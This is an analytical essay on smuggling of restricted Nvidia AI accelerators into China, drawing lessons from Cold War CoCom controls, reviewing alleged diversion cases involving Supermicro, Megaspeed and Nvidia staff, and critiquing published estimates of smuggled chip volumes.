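The two causes are hard to separate in computing, though. The CIA attributed the lag partly to shortages of good test equipment and computer-aided design, and CoCom restricted both. A factory that can't buy instruments, spare parts or a visit from the manufacturer's engineers will absorb technology badly whatever its managers' incentives, so CoCom may have made Soviet absorption worse. Hanson himself concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. Even so, Lind and Mastanduno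 are likely right that the Soviet economy did more damage than CoCom.

They point to Chinese industries in which local firms began with foreign technology and came to lead the world. China now accounts for about 80% of exported solar cells and of the lithium-ion battery supply. In an arrangement close to the reverse of the Soviet one, Chinese firms face foreign competitors and sell to huge civilian markets, and the government encourages them to share technology with the armed forces.

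One weakness of this comparison is that Chinese solar companies learned their trade in open markets, with Australian scientific expertise and Californian venture capital. Export controls are meant to take away that kind of help. A better test is what Chinese firms do under restriction. Lind and Mastanduno cite the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which made advanced chips with older machines, though far fewer of them worked than at TSMC. They also cite Huawei, which built 5G base stations with older types of chips when it lost access to newer ones. Both companies adapted in ways that Soviet industry rarely could.

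Lind and Mastanduno go further and suggest that scarcity may be making Chinese firms more innovative, but their evidence for this is weaker. One study they cite on firms' patenting examined American anti-dumping measures, which limit what Chinese exporters can sell in the United States. Chip controls instead limit what companies can buy.

### One sample or a hundred thousand

The obvious reply to the absorption argument is that accelerators are a different sort of good. A Soviet design bureau could learn a lot from one radar manual or memory tester. A Chinese company can study one H100, but copying it would take a factory able to make such a chip. Training a frontier model also takes tens of thousands of chips or more, and China has to obtain that many however good it is at absorption.

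A state evading chip controls also has to keep obtaining chips. World AI computing capacity is doubling about every nine months, so if a state acquired a large stock and then got nothing more, its share of the world total would fall to 40% of its original level after one year and 16% after two. To hold its share steady through smuggling alone, it would have to double its stock every nine months too. Toshiba Machine's milling machines, by contrast, could keep shaping propellers for years after a single delivery.

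The Soviets smuggled in bulk. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that trading companies might be sending as many as 100 million integrated circuits a year to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. It also reported that Soviet buyers had legally bought hundreds of tons of the silicon used for chips before 1980 and turned to diversion once the West restricted it. The circuit figure is an upper estimate, but it suggests that a determined state can sustain a large illegal flow of small goods for years.

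Ordinary circuits were cheap and many firms made them, so they were harder to track than accelerators are. Training a large model also requires thousands of accelerators in one place, with fast connections and a great deal of electricity. A seller or government that is looking for that kind of purchase has a better chance of noticing it.

This reply limits the absorption argument but does not refute it. A leak's value depends on how much hardware gets through and how well the recipient uses it. Soviet ministries left about half of the hardware they acquired unused. Chinese AI companies probably waste much less, because they have capable engineers and an accelerator works the same way in Shenzhen as in California. A smuggled accelerator is therefore worth more in China than most smuggled machines were in the Soviet Union, but China would need a very large number of them before the controls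 failed by any test except complete denial.

The Soviet experience applies better to chipmaking machines than to finished chips. A country needs far fewer machines, they last for many years, and most of their value depends on the buyer's skill. If China absorbs this equipment as well as Lind and Mastanduno expect, leaked machines could do more lasting harm to the controls than a shipment of finished chips.

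### Growing lists and reluctant allies

Lind and Mastanduno draw two other lessons from CoCom, both about the countries imposing the controls. The first is that control lists tend to grow. In 1976 a Pentagon task force under Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, argued that the West should control know-how as well as products, because know-how let a country make the next product. Much of that knowledge had civilian uses, so the list spread into ordinary trade. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that almost anyone could buy in a shop. Crises added to the pressure to expand the list. After Soviet units invaded Afghanistan in trucks from a plant with Western equipment, politicians were furious that the West had treated the equipment as harmless.

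A longer list is harder to enforce and gives allies more reason to resent it. Lind and Mastanduno saw the same pattern in the American controls on China, which spread from particular companies to chips, chipmaking tools, software and high-bandwidth memory. They expected the list to grow further under President Trump, but that prediction has not held up well for accelerators, since Washington has relaxed its rules on the H20 and the H200. They also observed that Cold War presidents tightened and loosened controls to reward or punish Soviet behaviour, which irritated allies and exporters. That observation has held up better, since American officials similarly treated chip controls in 2025 as something to trade for Chinese minerals.

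Their second lesson is that allies will cooperate less against China than they did against the Soviet Union, when cooperation was already poor. CoCom's members faced a common military threat, and trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10% of their total trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals that their industries need. These governments also have no committee like CoCom to coordinate their controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, includes Russia, is not aimed at any particular country and lets each member decide what to export. Washington has negotiated with its allies one at a time, and Chinese companies used the delays to stockpile chipmaking machines before other governments' restrictions began.

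Disagreement among allies matters most for chipmaking machines, because Dutch and Japanese companies make many of them. The United States has more control over the sale of accelerators, but it still depends on other governments once the chips leave the factory, much as CoCom depended on Austrian and Swedish customs officers. A country that earns money from the trade and sees no threat from China has little reason to inspect shipments.

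## How do restricted accelerators reach China through third countries?

Smuggled accelerators mostly travel inside servers. Nvidia supplies chips to server makers such as Supermicro and Dell, which typically build eight of them into one machine and sell it to the company that will run it. Diversion usually starts with an ordinary sale, in which a genuine manufacturer sells a server to a paying buyer in a country that can legally receive it, but the declared end user is false.

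Until November 2026, American exporters could sell such servers to companies in Singapore, Malaysia and several of their neighbours without a licence, so BIS did not see the orders in advance. From October 2023, however, they needed a licence if the buyer was headquartered in China, wherever it took delivery. But the exporter had to work out who the buyer was, and the government's main chance to catch a misidentified buyer was an inspection after delivery.

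### The Supermicro servers, from order to delivery

The most detailed public account of the whole route comes from a criminal case in New York. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men connected with Supermicro, a Californian company that builds AI servers. Wally Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran business development. Steven Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a press release summarising the indictment, describes how the servers moved from order to delivery. The account is the prosecutors' version, and only Sun has admitted guilt.

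Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and that they told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers in its own name. False records then allegedly presented Company-1 as the end user. Supermicro should have caught this by checking who its customer was and what it wanted the servers for, but if the prosecutors are right, two of the people vouching for the customer were Supermicro managers who knew where the servers were going. The payments passed through New York banks, which would have seen a permitted company paying an American manufacturer.

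Some front companies are much less convincing. In a Tampa case, the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people over Nvidia chips bound for China. The alleged buyer, Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A seller could have stopped the order by asking why an estate agent needed data-centre chips.

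Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious of Company-1 as its orders grew, and put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, controlled access during the audits and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. In the indictment's account, the team noticed the warning signs and more powerful colleagues worked around it. This is more troubling than a failure to detect the scheme, which an observer quoted by Fortune (2026) said had apparently occurred.

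The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went first to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. American customs officers could in principle have stopped them, but the declared destination was true and legal for that leg of the journey. Prosecutors describe the same difficulty in a Los Angeles case, in which goods labeled for Malaysia or Singapore left with papers that looked valid. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a third case, an alleged attempt to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand.

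Once Company-1 had the servers, a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Relabelling can happen earlier. Prosecutors in Houston allege that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings on the goods with the name of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN.

Customs officers in the transit country are the last people who can stop a server before it reaches China, but they have to detect it, and the export rule is American. Singapore has treated diversion as a fraud matter. Gao and Hawkins (2025) reported in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* that in March 2025 the country was investigating whether Dell and Supermicro servers sent on to Malaysia contained Nvidia chips barred from China. This suggests that the offence under local law was deceiving the supplier. Singapore has since charged another executive over questionable purchases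 of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

Much smaller consignments get through as well. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000, which is roughly the price of eight H100s. A shipment of that size fills only a few boxes, which makes it hard for officers to find.

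The remaining safeguard was to count the servers in the warehouse in person. In August 2025 Supermicro's auditors recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at non-working replicas, and that the real machines had already gone to China. One auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

Commerce Department officers planned their own inspection that December. On the 18th, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies for the inspection. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, moved them to the dummy servers and their boxes, and packed the dummies in Supermicro's packaging. Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. It is fairly easy to fool inspectors this way if they only count boxes and serial numbers, but much harder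 if they insist on switching on a random sample of the servers.

The defendants and brokers allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to agree on quantities and delivery addresses in China, where no American check applied.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure that news reports often misstate as the amount smuggled. The Justice Department quantifies diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. That is about a fifth of the two years' purchases in roughly three weeks, so by then the route could handle very large volumes.

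Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A plea agreement dated 12 November requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, so prosecutors still have to prove his role. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive says the three deceived the company, which has cut ties with them.

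### Megaspeed's missing chips

The Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, when BIS tightened its rule on chip exports. A sworn Justice Department (2025) complaint in Houston alleges that another conspiracy began on 1 November 2023. That same month, a little-known Singaporean company called Megaspeed changed owners. The dates suggest that the tighter rule prompted much of the organised evasion.

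Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. It began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, which sold it in 2023 to a British Virgin Islands holding company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November, the holding company sold Megaspeed to a new Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

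McGuire (2026) points out in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the sale came three weeks after the rule on Chinese-headquartered companies. Megaspeed had no customers or experience of running data centres at the time, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, obtained billions of dollars in financing and spent the money on chips. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 chips, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. More than half of the chips were from the Blackwell generation, which Washington has not allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

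Megaspeed is under two separate suspicions, either of which would be serious on its own. The first is that it was really a Chinese company, in which case suppliers needed licences for its chips even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. The second is that it sent some of the chips to China.

C4ADS found that Megaspeed had a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, but Nvidia said in December 2025 that the company was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Sources also disagree about who ran Megaspeed. Thairath Online names Tan as chief executive, while a joint statement from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives that title to Alice Huang, whom officials interviewed in June 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that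 Huang was "not as important" at the company as she made out. A letter from Senator Cotton's office, citing press reports, describes near-empty offices and executives based mostly in China. Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official under President Biden, said in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* that Megaspeed had raised "many red flags".

The main evidence of diversion is a mismatch between the chips imported and those installed in data centres. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported more chips than it had deployed, according to a summary on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries news. The missing chips may be in China, but they could also have been in warehouses or at sites that Bloomberg's reporters didn't know about. American officials did find controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Nvidia said in December 2025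 that its inspections had accounted for every chip, and Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed then imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips. The list covers only Nvidia's own sales, and Megaspeed bought many of its servers from other companies. One of its main suppliers was Aivres, an American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that cannot buy controlled goods without a licence. McGuire thinks Aivres may have supplied some of the later chips too.

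Aivres, which is Chinese-owned, could buy the chips without approval from BIS because American rules did not forbid their sale to Chinese firms inside the United States, where no export takes place. It could then ship servers to Megaspeed, a company with Chinese roots, without a licence as long as Megaspeed counted as Singaporean.

No charges against Megaspeed have been announced, and it denies wrongdoing. The joint statement describes a Commerce Department investigation that began in 2024 and became a criminal investigation led by the Justice Department after the June 2025 inspection. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported what it imported. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). An accurate census would settle much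 of the second suspicion, though the result will be more persuasive if someone not paid by Megaspeed repeats the count.

### The Taiwanese indictment

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people for illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers. The case concerns 130 servers built around Nvidia's B300, a newer and faster chip than any named in the Supermicro indictment. Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China. At eight accelerators per server, that would be about 590 chips, far fewer than Megaspeed imported.

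The defendants matter more than the quantity. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, they include Supermicro employees and a Taiwan-based senior manager at Nvidia, surnamed Zhang, whom prosecutors call the "central figure". This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports, and no court has ruled on the charges.

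In their indictments, Taiwanese and American prosecutors both allege that people inside the supplier were central to the scheme. The controls depend on suppliers to question suspicious orders, but a manager who is helping the smugglers can answer those questions for the customer. If either set of prosecutors is right, more paperwork from buyers would not have helped much.

### What Nvidia knew

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he saw no evidence of chip diversion to China, a claim he had made for years (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). That same month, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. In December, it was still telling reporters that its own investigations had found no diversion and that Megaspeed's services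 were lawful.

On 1 December 2026, two House committees interviewed Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang behind closed doors about chip diversion. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, said Huang acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China*, 2026). In a narrower written statement, Huang said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any chips.

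Two days later he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. He said he had probably become aware around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some Nvidia chips into China. He said he had not known at the time of any diversion by Megaspeed and could not answer for the companies to which his customers resold chips. Senators asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed but did not get a number. McGuire, who thinks the hearings mainly needed to establish that number, called his answers evasive.

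"Around 2025" is vague enough to fit the denial of May 2025 if he learned of the smuggling later that year, but it is harder to reconcile with the company's statements that December. Nvidia may be able to say truthfully that it had found no proof and had dropped Megaspeed as a precaution. Still, a company that had stopped selling to a customer during a federal investigation was in a poor position to vouch for that customer. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials told the company and when (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

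### The Chinese state as buyer, bystander and possible organiser

Chinese state bodies buy restricted chips. C4ADS examined procurement records from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Most of these institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry. They often bought the chips as part of large contracts for many products, and the suppliers were typically regional resellers that Nvidia had not authorised.

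The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, bought four A100s through a subsidiary of a state-linked conglomerate, according to C4ADS's fact sheet *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*. Other examples in the fact sheet are weaker. A Shanghai Maritime University tender had not yet led to a contract, and the only Nvidia product listed for a Peking University hospital was a network switch.

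Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers. The researchers counted only chips named in the documents, over about six months, and think the true figure is almost certainly higher. In a larger search for the data company WireScreen, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 procurement records from the Chinese military and government and identified 374 companies in the supply network. Many of the notices named Nvidia products, and some appeared on the military's official procurement channels. The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's listed Chinese partners had won bids to supply organisations that the US government had blacklisted for military ties, though the records didn't show that every deal included Nvidia products.

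These records don't show how the chips got into China. An A100 that a university bought in 2025 might have arrived legally before October 2022 and changed hands since. A800s and H800s might also have arrived legally, because Nvidia lawfully sold them to China until October 2023. All three models appear in the military's records. H100s are better evidence of smuggling because the controls began almost as soon as Nvidia started shipping them. So procurement records show that the controls have not kept American chips from military users, but the records are a poor guide to how many of those chips were smuggled.

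The evidence that Beijing tolerates the trade is stronger. Reselling a restricted chip inside China is legal, so sellers make little effort to hide it. Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, sold about 300 Supermicro and Dell machines to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The invoices were in the records of the State Taxation Administration, which suggests that Sharetronic did not expect its own government to object. The invoices do not identify the chips, but every version of those servers would have needed an American licence.

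There is much less evidence that the state directs the trade by ordering the goods and organising the route. The Justice Department's account of the Supermicro case mentions only "customers in China" and identifies no government agency. Universities that advertise for Nvidia chips and buy them from local resellers are behaving like ordinary grey-market customers. No public evidence shows anything like the Soviet system, in which ministries' requests went through a commission to the intelligence services. Beijing also refused to let in legal H200s, which would be strange if it were secretly organising purchases of similar chips, although it may have done so to protect Huawei's sales.

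Megaspeed is the most likely exception. Grunewald reports that the US government suspects a senior Megaspeed executive of spying for China. If that is true and the spying involved the company's purchases, then Megaspeed, the largest chip importer in Southeast Asia, was partly a state operation. But the suspected spying may be unrelated to the purchases, and the joint statement from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice does not mention espionage.

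The lack of public proof of a state-run Chinese procurement programme is only limited evidence that none exists. The Soviet programme ran for years before Vetrov's files exposed it. A similar Chinese programme would not publish its tenders, so researchers who rely on public records would probably miss it. For now, the evidence best fits a government that tolerates evasion and also buys some of the goods.

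## How many accelerators have been smuggled into China?

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. It concluded that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, and it was 90% confident that the total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time, or roughly what the American developer xAI had. Nvidia has called the smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is a fair description relative to Nvidia's worldwide sales, but the smuggled chips are a much larger share of China's own supply.

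Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The diversion estimate starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains, and the resale estimate starts with the people selling them inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree. Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation for each estimate, repeatedly picking a random value for every unknown from a plausible range and calculating the total, to see how much the totals varied.

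### From alleged cases to a total

The diversion estimate begins with twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and news investigations, that together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000), make up nine-tenths of the total. The other ten, including one involving a college student with six A100s, add up to about 28,000 H100e.

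Epoch AI then makes three corrections. Some of the chips in a real scheme may never have reached China, some reports are false or exaggerated, and nobody has discovered the rest of the trade. The notes to its estimate give enough detail to redo the sum by hand:

1. For Supermicro, Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. The midpoint is three-quarters of the alleged amount, or about 106,000 H100e.
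2. For Megaspeed, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips did. The midpoint is about 56,000 H100e.
3. Adding 28,000 for the smaller cases gives 190,000.
4. Epoch AI assumes that the reporting is about 80% accurate overall, which leaves 152,000.

The last step is to divide the known number of smuggled chips by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that indictments or journalists have revealed. If that share is a quarter, the total is four times the known number.

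| Detection rate | Estimated total through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,520,000 |
| 25% | 608,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 530,000 for the diversion side, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate in the hand calculation produces almost the same range.

The other unknowns matter much less than the detection rate. With that rate held at 25%, raising the number of chips smuggled by Megaspeed from zero to 50,000 raises the total from 430,000 to 780,000. Supermicro's range gives totals from 490,000 to 720,000, and Epoch AI's range for the accuracy of reporting (61% to 94%) gives totals from 460,000 to 710,000. Setting all three to their lowest or highest values at once gives totals from 240,000 to 1.05 million, a factor of about four, while varying the detection rate alone changes the total by a factor of eight.

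Epoch AI gives two different ranges for this rate. The main text has a 90% interval of 10–80% and a median of 25%, while a note has 10–60% and a median of 24.5%. The note's median is the geometric mean of 10 and 60. But the published median of 530,000 H100e implies a rate nearer 29%, which is close to the geometric mean of 10 and 80. Perhaps Epoch AI widened the range late and forgot to update the note. The difference affects only the low end of the smuggling estimate, which is about 250,000 H100e at a rate of 60% and 190,000 at 80%.

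The bigger problem is that nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which it puts at 25% and 33%. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is roughly what happened with Supermicro, where one indictment revealed two years of purchases. But tax evaders and fraudsters are mostly within reach of the government they are cheating, whereas the final buyers of smuggled chips live under a government that tolerates the trade. An estimate based on this comparison could easily be off by a factor of two.

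Detecting past shipments is also much easier than stopping one in transit. Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). At ordinary server prices, that is perhaps 360 H100s, or about half a day of smuggling at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025.

Because the method assumes a fixed detection rate, it multiplies each new scheme that prosecutors uncover by about four and adds the result to the total. Supermicro alone contributes about 340,000 of the 608,000 H100e in the middle row of the table. But a large discovery might mean that investigators had found a bigger share of the trade than previously thought, in which case the total should rise much less.

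### Vendors, volumes and prices

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, so it doesn't require the detection rate. Epoch AI took this approach from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

The vendor numbers come mostly from journalists. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips, and spoke to 11. Many sellers handled a few dozen chips a month. One vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and another described a single order for 2,000.

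For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips, which gives a total of about 118,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports, and Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips go through vendors. Dividing by 0.82 to include the direct imports raises the total to about 144,000.

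That sum understates the likely total, because a few very large vendors pull the average well above the middle value. If volumes follow the long-tailed distribution that such a range suggests, the average is about 2,700 chips per vendor and the total is nearly 250,000. The uncertainty in the total also depends on how closely vendors' volumes move together. The range is very wide if they all rise and fall together, but much narrower if they vary independently, because high and low volumes then mostly cancel out. Epoch AI assumed something in between, with a shared market-wide shock plus individual variation.

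The market seems to have grown busier in 2025, when Washington temporarily banned the H20. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* described sellers openly advertising H100s, H200s and B200s on Chinese social media, and one distributor said there was no shortage. The newspaper's $1 billion figure covers about three months, and Epoch AI converts it to roughly 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Because one reseller, Gate of the Era, accounted for nearly $400 million of that total, Epoch AI raised its upper limit on a single vendor's sales in that period to an annual rate of 40,000 chips.

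CNAS also tried counting advertisements, and found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Where sellers gave a stock figure, the average was about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Brokers can advertise goods they don't have, and several can advertise the same server.

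Prices are a little easier to estimate. One smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. Two other deals in Epoch AI's list, for about 2,000 chips at $103 million and 4,800 at $230 million, come to about $51,500 and $48,000 per chip. Epoch AI puts the usual mark-up at 50–100% over the manufacturer's price. That is expensive, but not enough to suggest that the chips are nearly unobtainable. It also leaves room for losses, since a smuggler who buys at $30,000 a chip and sells at $50,000 could lose two shipments in five and still cover the cost of the chips.

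### Why averaging narrows the range

The resale estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then repeatedly drew one random value from each of the resale and diversion estimates and took a weighted average, with more weight on diversion because indictments contain specific quantities.

| Estimate | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Top divided by bottom |
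|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million | 8.9 |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million | 10 |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 5.5 |

The combined range is narrower because an extreme value from one distribution is usually averaged with an ordinary value from the other. If the two are independent, the chance that both values fall in the lowest 5% of their distributions is one in 400. Averaging also raises the median, because both distributions have long tails of very high values, and one such value makes the average high even when the other is modest.

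This narrowing is justified only to the extent that the errors on the two sides are independent. A rough calculation that gives diversion 60% of the weight and treats the errors as unrelated reproduces the published interval almost exactly. If the errors instead moved together, the same weighting would give an interval of about 200,000 to 1.9 million.

The truth is probably somewhere between these. Five of the twelve cases, all small, appear on both lists, and both sides rely heavily on the same few newspapers. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the servers in the Financial Times report may be the Supermicro servers in the indictment. The 90% interval is therefore likely too narrow, though perhaps not by much.

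### The estimates from CNAS and ChinaTalk

CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk started from that figure, ran its own simulation for 2025, and reached a cumulative total of 452,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's comparison gives slightly different medians for CNAS because Epoch AI worked from the model's code.

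| Period | Earlier estimate | Chips | H100e | Epoch AI, chips | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | The two combined | 378,000 | 452,000 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

(The rows don't add up exactly, partly because the median of a sum is not the sum of the medians.)

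Epoch AI's cumulative figure is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in H100e. The estimates differ more over which chips were smuggled than over how many. For 2024, CNAS assumed that about two-thirds of the chips were H100s or H200s and the rest were old A100s, whereas Epoch AI put the newer chips' share at 83%. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwell chips, which count for around 2.5 H100e each, while ChinaTalk's figures imply a share closer to 30%. Epoch AI's assumption looks better supported, since the Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after model and prosecutors say the Supermicro scheme was shipping it by April 2025.

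ChinaTalk also counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as a full H100e, although CNAS's own mix of models comes to only about 103,000 H100e. It calculated its 90% interval, 193,500 to 1,345,000, by adding the two years' lower bounds and adding their upper bounds. This is right only if the errors in both years went the same way, so the range is probably somewhat too wide.

The overlap between the three estimates' ranges is weak corroboration because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for vendors and volumes. Epoch AI also received comments from the people who produced the other two estimates. If journalists have misjudged the typical vendor, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. A single case can also shift such a model's results considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e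 after the Supermicro news.

Customs statistics provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 100,000 H100e if the chips were all H100s at ordinary prices, or about 180,000 if they had the same mix of models as the Supermicro scheme.

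Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as two customs services classifying a machine differently or disagreeing about which country it came from. Still, $3.2 billion is a large discrepancy, and it concerns only one route. Grunewald reports that the front company in the Supermicro case was in Thailand, so the $3.2 billion probably excludes most of those servers. Together, the discrepancy and the Supermicro servers make a total of at least 200,000 H100e quite plausible, even without relying on vendor counts or a detection rate.

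### What forecasters expected in 2023

The CNAS model derives from a forecast made before the large-scale trade began. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in early October 2023, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected smugglers to bring in only hundreds of controlled chips that year. They forecast that smugglers would bring in about 5,500 chips in 2025, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000, if people linked to China aimed for large-scale smuggling and nobody introduced new countermeasures. They put the probability of more than 25,000 at about 20%.

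The forecast for 2023 seems sound. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a House committee in written testimony that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. His industry sources said large operations were under way by early 2024. That summer, reporters at The Information interviewed people in eight networks, each with evidence of completed deals worth over $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, the eight networks would have moved at least 16,000 H100s.

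The forecast for 2025 was much too low. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 280,000 chips and ChinaTalk's is 216,000, both above the top of the forecast's 95% interval. Allegations in the Supermicro case point to the same error without relying on either model. Prosecutors say the defendants sent $510 million of servers to China in about three weeks. Those servers would hold around 16,000 chips, three times the forecast for the whole year.

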